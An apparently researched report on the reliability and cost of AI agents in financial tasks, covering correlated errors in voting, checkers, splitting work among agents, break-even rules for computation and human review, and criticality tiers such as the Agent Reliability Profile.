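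The last column shows how much the benefit of voting depends on errors being independent. The chance that none of the 2,000 checks is misread the same way by every vote is 0.999^2,000, or 13.5%. Adding votes can't raise the chance of a perfect run above that, because every vote on such a check gives the same wrong answer. Voting still cuts the model's mistakes from about 40 a month to about two, but those two are harder to notice because a clerk can't find them by looking for disagreement between votes.

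### Why attempts make the same mistakes

Repeated attempts use the same model and usually the same document. If a supplier prints the order number where the invoice number normally goes, every attempt may pick the wrong one. Researchers call such mistakes correlated errors. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as one model makes more attempts, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

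According to the same paper, N votes with an average correlation of ρ count as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.4, five attempts count as about 1.9 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would count as only 2.5.

How independent a model's repeated attempts are depends heavily on the task. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen Tower of Hanoi moves and found none that it got wrong both times. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), by contrast, reports that when models predicted how individual people would vote, Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. For the group of voters that the models predicted worst, five runs were no more accurate than one. Matching an invoice to an order may resemble the puzzle, while judging whether a letter is genuine is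 probably closer to predicting a vote.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several developers may not improve accuracy, because their mistakes overlap too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not always select that answer.

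Small models also tend to make similar errors when they estimate unknown quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between two models' errors, though a few extreme questions inflated this figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. Errors were not clearly more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families.

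Using better models does not necessarily make their errors less correlated. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 300 models in which errors were most correlated among the larger and more accurate ones, even when they came from different providers. In the paper's own work on trading, models that had no contact with each other still agreed on their signals. A firm that polls several models before a trade could therefore mistake a shared bias for strong evidence for the trade.

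Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared deliberately varied groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The varied groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On nine, the reduction was 0.2 to 2 per 100. On the tenth, the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, it was 4.3 per 100, mostly because the varied groups more often failed to reach a majority. For a payment, the lack of a majority may be a good outcome, because a person can review the case before any money moves.

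A firm that mixes models should prevent any one family from dominating the vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, suggests voting within each family first and then between families. Otherwise, ten models from one family whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 would count as ten votes, though they are equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. The benefit is smaller where models in the same family are no more alike than models from different families, as with the small estimating models.

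A firm can measure how often models make the same mistakes on its own work. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyzed 174,384 votes by 28 models on four sets of accept-or-reject decisions. They estimated the correlations between the models' errors from half of the cases, then predicted the losses from group decisions on the other half. Their predictions explained 97% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% when they assumed independence. For invoices, a company could run two models on several thousand past checks with known answers. If each model gets 2% wrong independently, both should be wrong on about four checks in 10,000. A much higher number would mean that the second model catches fewer of the first one's mistakes than its 2% error rate suggests.

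### The "Six Sigma Agent"

The assumption of independence is most harmful when it supports a claim of near-perfect reliability. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Six Sigma Agent* an error rate of 3.4 per million actions, a quality standard that manufacturers call Six Sigma. The individual models in their system get 5% of actions wrong. The system divides a task into small actions and makes five attempts at each, using one or more models. It then groups answers with similar meanings and selects from the largest group. When the answers disagree, it makes up to eight more attempts.

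The paper argues that attempts are independent because each uses different random choices of words and because, by its account, a 2023 study of reasoning tasks found that varied attempts are effectively independent. But random word choice doesn't change what a model has learned or the document it is given. It can make a model add up a column differently the second time, but it provides no new information that would help it detect a convincing forgery.

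Patel and colleagues say they evaluated the system on three business uses, including invoice reconciliation. But according to an appendix, they calculated the error rates with the standard formula for independent votes. The rates therefore assume that the votes are independent and can't be evidence that they are. For 13 votes, the formula also gives about one error per million, not the headline figure of 3.4.

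The paper also contains a formula for correlated errors, which gives a very different result. It assumes that on a share ρ of actions, all the models are right or wrong together:

error rate = (1 − ρ) × (error rate with independent votes) + ρ × (error rate of one model)

The researchers report a correlation of about 0.08 between models of different families. If each model has a 5% error rate, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than 1,000 times the rate they claim. They still conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but their formula, solved correctly for 13 votes, allows only about 0.00005.

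At the reported correlation, voting would still reduce mistakes in 2,000 checks to about eight, compared with 100 for a single model. A more realistic benefit is that disagreement between attempts can expose a mistake, as in the paper's invoice example. When the system compared a $47,832.15 invoice with a contract, one of five attempts added up a column wrongly. The disagreement prompted four more attempts, which settled the total, and the system found an overcharge of $234.18. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' own confidence ratings are a poor guide to their mistakes, so disagreement between attempts may be a better reason to ask a person.

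### More votes or more reasoning?

A firm with a fixed budget for each check could spend it on one long attempt or on five short ones followed by a vote. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows that the better choice depends on which errors remain when the budget is large. Adding votes cannot remove errors that the attempts share, and some errors persist however long the model reasons.

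In an illustration with invented numbers, a short attempt fails 16% of the time, and unlimited reasoning would reduce this to 8%. If the attempts have a correlation of 0.2, voting can reduce the error rate to about 3%, which makes it the better choice. At a correlation of 0.8, voting cannot bring the rate below 13%, so longer reasoning is better. A firm can estimate its own numbers by testing both options on the same past cases.

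### A separate checker

A checker reads an agent's work and either accepts it or sends it back. Unlike a vote, it can reject an answer that every attempt gave. It can also examine how the agent reached the answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that examining the reasoning behind competing answers works better than counting the answers or asking a model to pick one. Such a check could catch an agent that matched an invoice to the wrong order, even if four other attempts made the same mistake.

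But a checker that is also a language model may be misled by whatever misled the agent. Anchan and Sen account for this by multiplying the share of errors a checker would normally catch by the share whose causes don't also mislead the checker. Suppose an agent gets 2% of the checks in the invoice run wrong, a checker catches 90% of those mistakes, and the agent redoes the ones caught with the same accuracy. The expected number of mistakes falls from 40 to about five. If half of the mistakes have causes that also mislead the checker, about 22 remain.

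That calculation leaves out false alarms, and there can be many of these because most of the work is right. A checker that wrongly rejected 1% of correct answers would send back about 20 of them a month. Each would need another attempt, which might produce a wrong answer.

A firm can reduce the causes of error that the agent and checker share by starting the checker in a new conversation, without the agent's earlier reasoning. Anchan and Sen cite research showing that a model asked to reconsider its answer in the same conversation tends to repeat its mistake. They expect a fresh start to help but have not tested this. Giving the checker new evidence should help more. If a forged letter fooled the agent, it can also fool a checker that reads the same letter, but the supplier's past invoices would give the checker something to compare the letter with.

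*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a system of this kind for reanalysing published research, in which no agent checks its own work. One agent must reproduce the original study's main results before anything else starts. Later, a separate reviewer compares another agent's code with the agreed definitions and the raw data, and sorts the problems it finds into blocking, major and minor. The reproduction test is probably the stronger safeguard, because it compares the work with a known result and doesn't rely on another model's opinion.

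In theory, checking works much better when a checker can fail to answer but can never approve something false. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses networks of agents under this assumption, which suits a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Its theory does not cover confident mistakes or correlated failures. A fixed rule that compares two account numbers comes close to meeting the assumption, but a model judging whether an email sounds genuine does not.

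Their analysis also shows what one can learn from testing several items at once. A pass clears every item in the group, but a failure means that at least one is wrong, and it identifies which one only when the others are already known to be right. Overlapping tests can narrow the search. Finding the wrong item matters in a batch of invoices, because rejecting the whole batch over one error would delay hundreds of correct payments.

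### Dividing the work among several agents

An agent's context is the text it has available at each step, including its instructions and earlier results. The context grows over a long task, and many models become less accurate as it does. Dividing the task among several agents gives each one a shorter context, but an agent that takes over partway has only the information the previous one passed on.

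Anchan and Sen measured both effects on a bookkeeping task. The small open model gpt-oss-20b had to keep an exact running balance through a list of transactions. Some transactions released or reversed earlier ones, which they identified only by a reference number. In one version, a single agent processed the whole list. In the other, a new agent took over after every five transactions, with a short note of the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both versions used the same 100 ledgers at each length.

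| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, new agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% per transaction when the context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was over 36,000. Dividing the work avoided most of that increase, but the divided system still balanced only one long ledger in ten, which is too few for any company to use. The test covered only one small model at a low reasoning setting, so larger models may do much better with either setup.

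Dividing the work did not always use more tokens. At 20 transactions, the divided version wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in the notes. At 100, the two wrote about the same amount, but the single agent processed ten times as much input because it reread the whole history at every step.

The notes themselves lost information. Anchan and Sen estimated that, after allowing for the shorter context, a 137-token note reduced the chance of getting the next five transactions right by about 7%, and a 255-token note by about 1.5%. These estimates are uncertain, and the plausible range for a note of intermediate length included no loss. Even small losses add up over many handovers.

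Dividing the work is therefore harmful if a model's accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows, because each handover then risks a loss and gains nothing. For instance, the same model's accuracy at arithmetic barely fell when the researchers put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before a problem. But the model left out the required answer line in about a quarter of its responses, even though the number was usually right. A payment program that expects that line would fail on all of those responses. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix this more cheaply than adding agents, but the researchers did not test it.

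The invoice run is easy to divide because most invoices are largely independent of each other. A fresh agent can handle each one with its order and delivery note. To find out whether the company has already paid, the agent can search the payment records instead of relying on another agent's summary. MAKER avoided losing information in a similar way, by passing on the complete position of the disks.

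How a firm divides the work matters more than how many agents it uses. Anchan and Sen discuss an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, who compared six automated systems for organising agents with a simple vote among one model's attempts. The vote did better in almost every comparison, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The exception was a task in which investors' transactions were scattered through long price tables. For that task, experts designed a division with separate agents to extract and calculate each investor's figures. It raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and the cost from $478 to $555. The automated systems gained at most 6.6 points on the same task and cost two to five times as much as the vote. The experts' division hardly helped the older GPT-4o, whose score went from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because that model could not do the individual steps reliably even with a short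 context.

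## When are the extra cost and delay worth paying?

A slower configuration is worth paying for when the errors it prevents would cost more than the extra work. To judge this, a company needs to know the added cost per action, how much the chance of an error falls, and the net loss from an error after recoveries and repairs.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a fast setting costs c₁ per payment and makes an error with probability p₁. A slow setting costs c₂ and makes one with probability p₂. If an error causes an average net loss of L, each payment costs c₁ + p₁L on average with the fast setting and c₂ + p₂L with the slow one. The slow setting is cheaper overall when:

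L > (c₂ − c₁) / (p₁ − p₂)

The added cost should include the cost of waiting. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) puts a dollar price on each error and each minute of delay, then compares three models that reason at length with three that do not. The reasoning models made far fewer errors on 500 of the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

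When waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20 (the paper's abstract gives an even lower figure, $0.01). At a wage of $2.40 an hour, five minutes of rework costs that much. When waiting cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $100. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating real work should usually choose the most powerful model available. However, their thresholds come from 2025 models answering maths questions, so a company paying invoices has to work out its own thresholds.

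### The rule applied to invoices

In this example, which uses invented figures, the fast setting costs $0.05 per invoice and gets one payment in 200 wrong. The slow setting adds longer reasoning, repeated attempts and a checker, costs $1.50 per invoice, and gets one payment in 2,000 wrong. It costs $1.45 more per invoice and lowers the error rate by 0.0045, so it breaks even when the average net loss from a wrong payment is $1.45 / 0.0045, or about $322.

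The company could also have a person review each payment after the slow setting has finished. Review costs $8 per payment and catches 70% of the remaining errors. Because so few errors remain, review prevents only one error in about 2,860 payments, so it breaks even when an error causes a net loss of about $22,900.

The net loss from a wrong payment is usually smaller than the payment. If the company recovers 80% of the money and spends $50 fixing the error, the slow setting is worth its cost for payments above about $1,360, and human review is worth its cost for payments above about $114,000. The table applies these figures to a run of 400 invoices averaging $8,400, the average payment in Coupa's first batches.

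| Configuration | Running cost | Expected errors | Expected net loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $20 | 2 | $3,460 | $3,480 |
| Slow | $600 | 0.2 | $346 | $946 |
| Slow, with review of every payment | $3,800 | 0.06 | $104 | $3,904 |

Reviewing every payment would cost more than running the fast setting and accepting its errors. The company would do better to run the slow setting on everything and review only the few very large payments. If it kept the fast setting, review would be worth the cost for payments as small as about $11,200, because the fast setting makes ten times as many errors as the slow one.

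The share of a wrong payment that can be recovered matters as much as the payment's size. If a fraudster keeps everything, review breaks even at a payment of about $22,800. If an honest supplier returns 95% of a duplicate payment, review breaks even at about $456,000. It can therefore make sense to review a $30,000 payment to a new bank account but release $100,000 to a long-standing supplier without review.

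### When an extra step adds errors

The rule depends on the slower configuration making fewer errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version that also accounts for reviewer mistakes. Review is worthwhile only when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the agent is right, r is the probability that a reviewed item is still wrong, c is the cost of review, and L is the loss from an error. If reviewed items are wrong as often as unreviewed ones, review is never worthwhile, however large the loss.

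Even rare reviewer errors matter a great deal when the agent is already accurate. In the invoice example, review removes errors from 0.035% of payments. If reviewers also introduced an error into one correct payment in 3,000, they would cancel nearly all of that benefit, and the break-even net loss would rise from $22,900 to $480,000.

Paying for more computation can make results worse. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), researchers added an investigating agent to a conventional fraud classifier and tested it on 60 cases. The agent changed the verdict in eight of them, correcting two errors and introducing six. The researchers then added a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent contradicted a confident classifier. The rule sent two cases, both agent errors, but missed the agent's other 19 errors. The researchers designed it after seeing the failures, so it may do worse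 on new cases.

### When the error rates are uncertain

A company rarely knows its error rates precisely. Suppose it tests both settings on 2,000 past invoices, and the fast one gets ten wrong and the slow one gets one wrong. These results match the rates in the example, but a single error is so little evidence that the 95% range for the slow setting runs from about one error in 360 payments to one in 79,000. The table shows how the thresholds change when one assumption changes.

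| Assumption | Slow setting pays above | Human review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1,360 | $114,000 |
| Fast setting errs once in 100 | $510 | $114,000 |
| Fast setting errs once in 400 | $3,400 | $114,000 |
| Slow setting errs once in 400 | $2,650 | $22,600 |
| Slow setting errs once in 10,000 | $1,230 | $571,000 |
| Reviewers catch 35% of errors | $1,360 | $228,000 |

In every row, the slow setting is worth its price for an average payment of $8,400, so the company can choose it without further testing. But the threshold for human review varies 25-fold across the rows. Zellinger and Thomson recommend this kind of calculation when costs are uncertain, and note that the best choice is often the same over a wide range of costs.

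For payments within the uncertain range, the company can compare the cost of an unnecessary review with the cost of skipping a worthwhile one. If the slow setting makes an error on one payment in 2,000, reviewing a $60,000 payment wastes about $4 on average. If it makes an error on one in 400, skipping the review loses about $13 on average. The company should therefore review the payment unless it is fairly sure that the lower error rate is correct.

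The agent could also escalate a payment whenever its own confidence is too low. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that, if the human reviewer is always right, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 1 minus the labour cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. With an $8 review and the $1,730 net loss on an average invoice, the threshold is 99.5%. The paper also proves that any consistent bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost. Here, a confidence error of half a percentage point could reverse the decision on almost every payment. Since Rabanser and colleagues found agents severely overconfident on customer service tasks, the size of the payment and the history of the account are probably safer grounds for escalation.

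### Where expected loss misleads

The break-even rule uses an average, which is a poor guide to a loss that would ruin the company. For example, a company might send its main supplier $3 million every month and fail if a fraudster took one of those payments. If one payment in 2,000 is lost this way, the average loss is $1,500 a month, so under the rule a check that removed the risk for $2,000 a month would not be worth its cost. Without the check, however, the company has about a 6% chance of failing within ten years. The $3 million figure understates the loss, because the owners would also lose the business, but even a correct average wouldn't determine how much risk of ruin to accept. They can decide that first and then look for the cheapest configuration that keeps the risk below that limit. A large bank could absorb the same loss, so it could rely on the average.

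Many small errors can also have one cause. If the slow setting's errors are independent, a run of 400 payments almost never contains more than two errors. Suppose instead that once in 400 runs, the agent applies a mistaken rule about foreign account numbers and misdirects 80 payments. The average is still 0.2 errors per run, but $672,000 goes to the wrong accounts in one day. A test on a few thousand past invoices would probably miss this, since it would happen only about once in 33 years of monthly runs.

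Fraud makes past error rates even less reliable. Once a forged invoice gets past an agent, the forger can send similar ones to every company that uses that agent.

The rule also leaves out harm to other people unless the company chooses to count it. Suppose a $500 payment goes astray. The company's net loss is $150, too little to justify the slow setting. If the unpaid supplier also loses $300, the total loss is $450, which is enough to justify it.

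A medical estimate by Zellinger and Thomson leaves out far more. They assume that a malpractice suit costs $500,000, that two thirds of suits follow a genuine error, and that doctors face one suit per 100,000 diagnoses and get one diagnosis in 100 wrong. On these figures, only one error in 1,500 leads to a suit, so they put the cost of a diagnostic error at about $333. This omits any harm the other 1,499 errors do to patients, so a hospital that used $333 in the rule would do far too little checking.

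### Delay as a risk

Delays can also cause losses. Some suppliers offer a discount for early payment, and a 2% discount on an $8,400 invoice would be worth $168. Human review of that invoice prevents an average loss of only about $0.61. If waiting for review made the company miss the discount on more than about one invoice in 280, review would lose more money than it saved, even before counting the reviewers' pay. Late payment can also bring penalties or lead a supplier to stop deliveries.

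Sending reviewers more work tends to lengthen delays and may make their reviews worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less reliable as requests pile up, so the best threshold for asking them depends on their current workload. Reviewing hundreds of small payments could therefore make people more likely to miss an error in a large one.

Waiting can be careless when fraud is suspected. If an agent takes ten minutes to decide whether to stop a transfer, the money may be gone. A bank can use a fast setting to place a temporary hold and a slower one to decide whether to lift it, since lifting a hold is easier than recovering a payment. The slower decision still needs a deadline, because a customer whose genuine house deposit is on hold could lose the purchase.

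In trading, the price can change while the agent reasons. If a stock moves 0.05% against a $1 million order during a review, the delay costs $500, over 60 times the review's $8 price. Movements that are equally likely in either direction cancel out on average, but a trader acting on news usually competes with others who have read it and may move the price first. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, notes that when an opportunity is brief, a faster decision can be worth more than a modest gain in accuracy. High-frequency traders decide in microseconds, which rules out long reasoning.

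Even when speed matters, the fastest setting is not always the best. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) tested language models in a simulated trading system and in the fighting game *Street Fighter*. In the game, models won more fights as their responses got faster, up to a point. Beyond that point they won fewer, because they made too many bad moves. A firm can look for a similar turning point by replaying past decisions at several speeds.

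### More computation or a cheaper safeguard?

A spending limit can be a much cheaper safeguard than more computation. Suppose the agent misses a decimal point and tries to pay $125,000 instead of $1,250. If the payment went through, the net loss would be about $24,800 using the invented figures. A $10,000 cap on unapproved payments would block the transfer however long the agent had reasoned.

The cap also simplifies the decision about human review. The largest wrong payment below the cap would cause a net loss of $2,050, far less than the $22,900 at which review breaks even, so the company can use the slow setting for those payments without human review. A person reviews payments above the cap. If 40 of the 400 invoices exceed it, reviewing them costs $320 a month, compared with $3,200 for all 400.

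A fraudster can get around a cap on each payment by sending ten invoices for $9,900 each, so the company also needs a limit on the total paid to any new account. The cap doesn't reduce the number of small errors either, so more computation may still be worthwhile for payments below it.

It makes sense to adopt cheap safeguards first because they can reduce the benefit of expensive ones. If comparing account numbers caught half the errors under both settings, the slow setting would prevent half as many as before. Its break-even net loss would double to about $644, which corresponds to a payment of nearly $3,000.

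### How falling model prices shift the balance

The price of a given level of AI performance falls an estimated 13-fold each year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research organisation Epoch AI. In January 2025, an OpenAI model needed about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer one matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later.

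Other measures show slower falls. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a benchmark score, while *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks list prices across the market, adjusted for model ability. On Zhu's measure, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in the last six months of that period. Zhu's data do not establish that the price of a completed task fell at all, but they include too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's estimate.

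The prices buyers pay may fall even more slowly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that prices adjusted for quality fell 71% a year while the average price paid per token fell only 17%. Sellers mostly kept the prices of existing models unchanged and offered better models at similar prices. A company therefore saves little by keeping the same model, and if it switches, it has to measure its error rates again.

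The table applies three of these rates to the running costs in the invoice example, with the error rates unchanged.

| Fall in running costs after a year | Slow setting breaks even at a net loss of | Slow setting pays for |
|---|---|---|
| None | $322 | Payments above $1,360 |
| 17% | $267 | Payments above $1,090 |
| 40% | $193 | Payments above $720 |
| 13-fold | $25 | Payments of any size |

After a 13-fold fall in model prices, the $50 repair cost alone would justify the slow setting. Human review would still break even at $114,000, because lower model prices would not reduce the cost of clerks. If newer models also made fewer errors, that break-even point would rise.

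The model with the lowest price per token may not have the lowest total cost. Meyerson and colleagues projected what several models would cost to solve their million-step puzzle with enough voting to correct the errors. Among the proprietary models, GPT-4.1 nano was the cheapest per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole task.

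### What banks say about the cost

Banks' AI bills have been rising even as token prices fall, because banks are using far more tokens. Royal Bank of Canada said in May 2026 that its token use had grown more than 500% since fiscal 2025, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026). Daly (2026) reports in *Why AI Spending Is Soaring* that suppliers have also replaced fixed licences with pricing by use, so each extra attempt or check now adds to the bill.

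PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026) reported that the bank has advised its staff to think twice about using AI. Some of its employees had used tokens worth more than their salaries, according to InfoMoney's *Bancos deram cheque em branco para IA e agora tentam conter gastos* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story. Only 12 of the world's 50 largest banks could state what they spend on AI. The others would struggle to apply a break-even rule because they lack a reliable figure for the added cost.

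Some of the spending had little to do with preventing errors. 经济观察报's *Token太烧钱，连“不差钱”的银行也扛不住了* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a bank department that set each employee a minimum daily number of tokens and marked down those who used fewer. An IT manager at another, medium-sized bank put its token bill for the first half of 2026 at about 9 million yuan, or 8% of the previous year's IT budget. In June the bank's management demanded a way to assess the return on every model and agent.

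Supervising an agent may cost more than the tokens it uses. EconoTimes reported an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight often makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of an agent doing one customer-service task at a bank, and tokens 20% to 25%. With that split, even a 13-fold fall in token prices would reduce that cost by less than a quarter. A bank would save more by halving the share of cases that people review, as long as errors in the cases it stopped reviewing would cost little.

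## How can task criticality decide which configuration runs?

A bank can safely cut back on human review only if it knows in advance which cases could do serious harm. It can identify them by sorting tasks into tiers of criticality, then give each tier its own configuration so that the expensive settings run only where an error would be serious.

### How one company sorts its IT requests

According to a case study in IMDA's framework, Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, scored every type of internal IT request before an agent took over the work. It scored them on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, then used the scores to set the tier for each type.

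| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Proposes a fix and adjusts it until the user is satisfied | Audit a sample of the agent's work afterwards |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, wrong data mappings | Checks logs, queries other systems and proposes a fix | An engineer approves the fix before it runs |
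| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Live software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | Do all the work |

The tier sets both how the agent reasons and how much autonomy it has. A password reset needs only a short exchange with the user, while a failed connection needs a longer investigation and an engineer's approval. Dayos keeps the agent out of tier 3 rather than trying to make it safe with more reasoning, and will reconsider as safeguards improve.

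The tiers need careful definition, because access requests are in tier 1 and changes to permissions in tier 3, but granting access often means changing a permission. IMDA reports that the switch took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates, so the case shows that a company can run an agent this way, but not that Dayos put tasks in the right tiers.

### What makes a task riskier

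IMDA also lists factors for judging whether a task suits an agent at all, some affecting an error's impact and others its likelihood.

| Affects | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Field of use | Summarising internal meetings | Executing financial transactions |
| Impact | Sensitive data | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Impact | Access to external systems | Internal tools only | Sends data to other companies |
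| Impact | Scope of actions | Reads data with a few set tools | Changes data or controls a whole computer |
| Impact | Reversibility | Books meetings | Emails outsiders |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Lists action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced policy to outside requests |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | Reads a trusted internal database | Browses the web |
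| Likelihood | Outside supplier | Built in-house | Bought from a vendor that reveals little |
| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent with a fixed sequence of steps | Several agents that affect one another |

External systems appear in both halves because an agent can damage them and can also be misled by information it gets from them. For example, an invoice agent that reads suppliers' emails could be deceived by a forged one.

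IMDA does not say how to combine the factors. Many firms score impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them, which gives a rare disaster (5 × 1) the same score as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5). Dayos avoided this by asking only about severity, reversibility and review. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, always puts a system in one of the two strictest tiers if a consequence is severe or irreversible, even if tests have verified the system's controls. The system goes in the strictest tier if the controls are unverified, the evidence is out of date, or the harm could begin before anyone detects the error.

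The same kind of scoring can determine how much scrutiny an agent gets before it starts work. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick approval process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may need a technical review and testing.

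### The Agent Reliability Profile

A tier needs a clear statement of what the agent may do, or nobody can test whether the agent stays within it. The Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in September 2026, is a standard form for such a statement. It describes one deployed agent, including its model, tools and credentials, and has four main parts:

- **Autonomy tier:** how much the agent does without a person
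- **Operating domain:** the use case, data, customers and countries it is meant for
- **Permitted and prohibited actions:** chosen from the twelve classes of action
- **Controls:** the approvals, spending limits, logs and other safeguards around it

The autonomy tiers resemble the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Each tier specifies what happens when the agent can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | What happens if it can't continue | Example |
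|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Not applicable | Drafts a summary for an analyst |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person carries on | Drafts one email to a client |
| T2 | Does a task of many steps, with a person approving every material action | The person carries on | Fills in a loan application, pausing before each entry |
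| T3 | Does the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a set warning appears | A person takes over on request | Closes low-risk trading alerts and escalates the rest |
| T4 | Acts without approval, inside limits that software enforces | The system moves to a safe state and notifies a person | Approves or declines card payments |

An agent with no specified limits or fallback gets the status U, for "unprofiled". An invoice agent would be at T2 if a clerk approves every payment and at T3 if the agent asks the clerk only about unusual ones. If the clerk approves payments without really reading them, the agent counts as T3 whatever the settings are. A higher tier isn't always riskier. Hsu and colleagues note that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

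The Profile also contains floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions. A high average can't offset failing one. For an agent that investigates possible financial crime, one floor is that it must not invent facts in a report. A single invented fact would block the Profile even if every other report were excellent.

A Profile expires after a set period or when something important changes, such as the model, the tools or the credentials. Hsu and colleagues imagine a bank's payment-exceptions agent that may read, analyse, draft and write to internal records but may not move money or contact customers. When the vendor releases a new model, the bank suspends the agent's Profile until it has repeated the tests. Even routine updates matter. In an experiment by Han, refreshing a credit model moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold for a loan.

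The evidence behind a Profile can come from the firm's documents, its own tests or an independent assessor's tests. Hsu and colleagues suggest stronger evidence for riskier agents but don't specify how strong it should be for each level of risk. They have not yet shown that two firms would describe the same agent in the same way, which is the first goal of their planned trials.

### Safety integrity levels

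Older engineering fields set numerical limits for their levels. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels for protective functions, such as shutting off gas when the pressure gets too high. If a function is needed only occasionally, its level limits how often it may fail when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures when needed |
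|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers choose the level by comparing how often an accident would happen without protection to how often they could tolerate it. Suppose the pressure gets too high once a year. If that would damage equipment, which the owners could accept once in 50 years, the shut-off may fail one time in 50, which is level 1. If it would cause an explosion, which they could accept only once in 5,000 years, the shut-off may fail only one time in 5,000, which is level 3.

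A company could set a target for its invoice checks in the same way. If it receives four forged changes of bank details a year and could accept one loss in 50 years, the check may miss no more than one forgery in 200, which would be in the level 2 range.

Showing that a language model meets such a target is harder. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one forgery in 200, the company would need to test it on about 600 forgeries without a miss. For a limit of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000. The test forgeries would also have to resemble future ones, but fraudsters change their methods to get past checks. The company might also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. For software, IEC 61508 relies largely on strict development methods, because program faults don't occur at random as failures from worn-out parts do.

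The Profile's floors don't set a failure rate for each severity level. That makes them easier to test, but a firm still has to decide how rare a given error must be.

### An easy task can be critical

Research on how models should divide their computation has mostly treated all errors as equally bad. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a method in which a checker examines more candidate steps where the model seems uncertain. On mathematics problems, the method was more accurate than voting and other standard approaches while using 44% fewer calls to the checker. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses the tools and the amount of searching separately for each problem. This raised a small Llama model's score on one mathematics test from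 43.8% to 65.4%, but helped less with the hardest problems, where the checker was less reliable.

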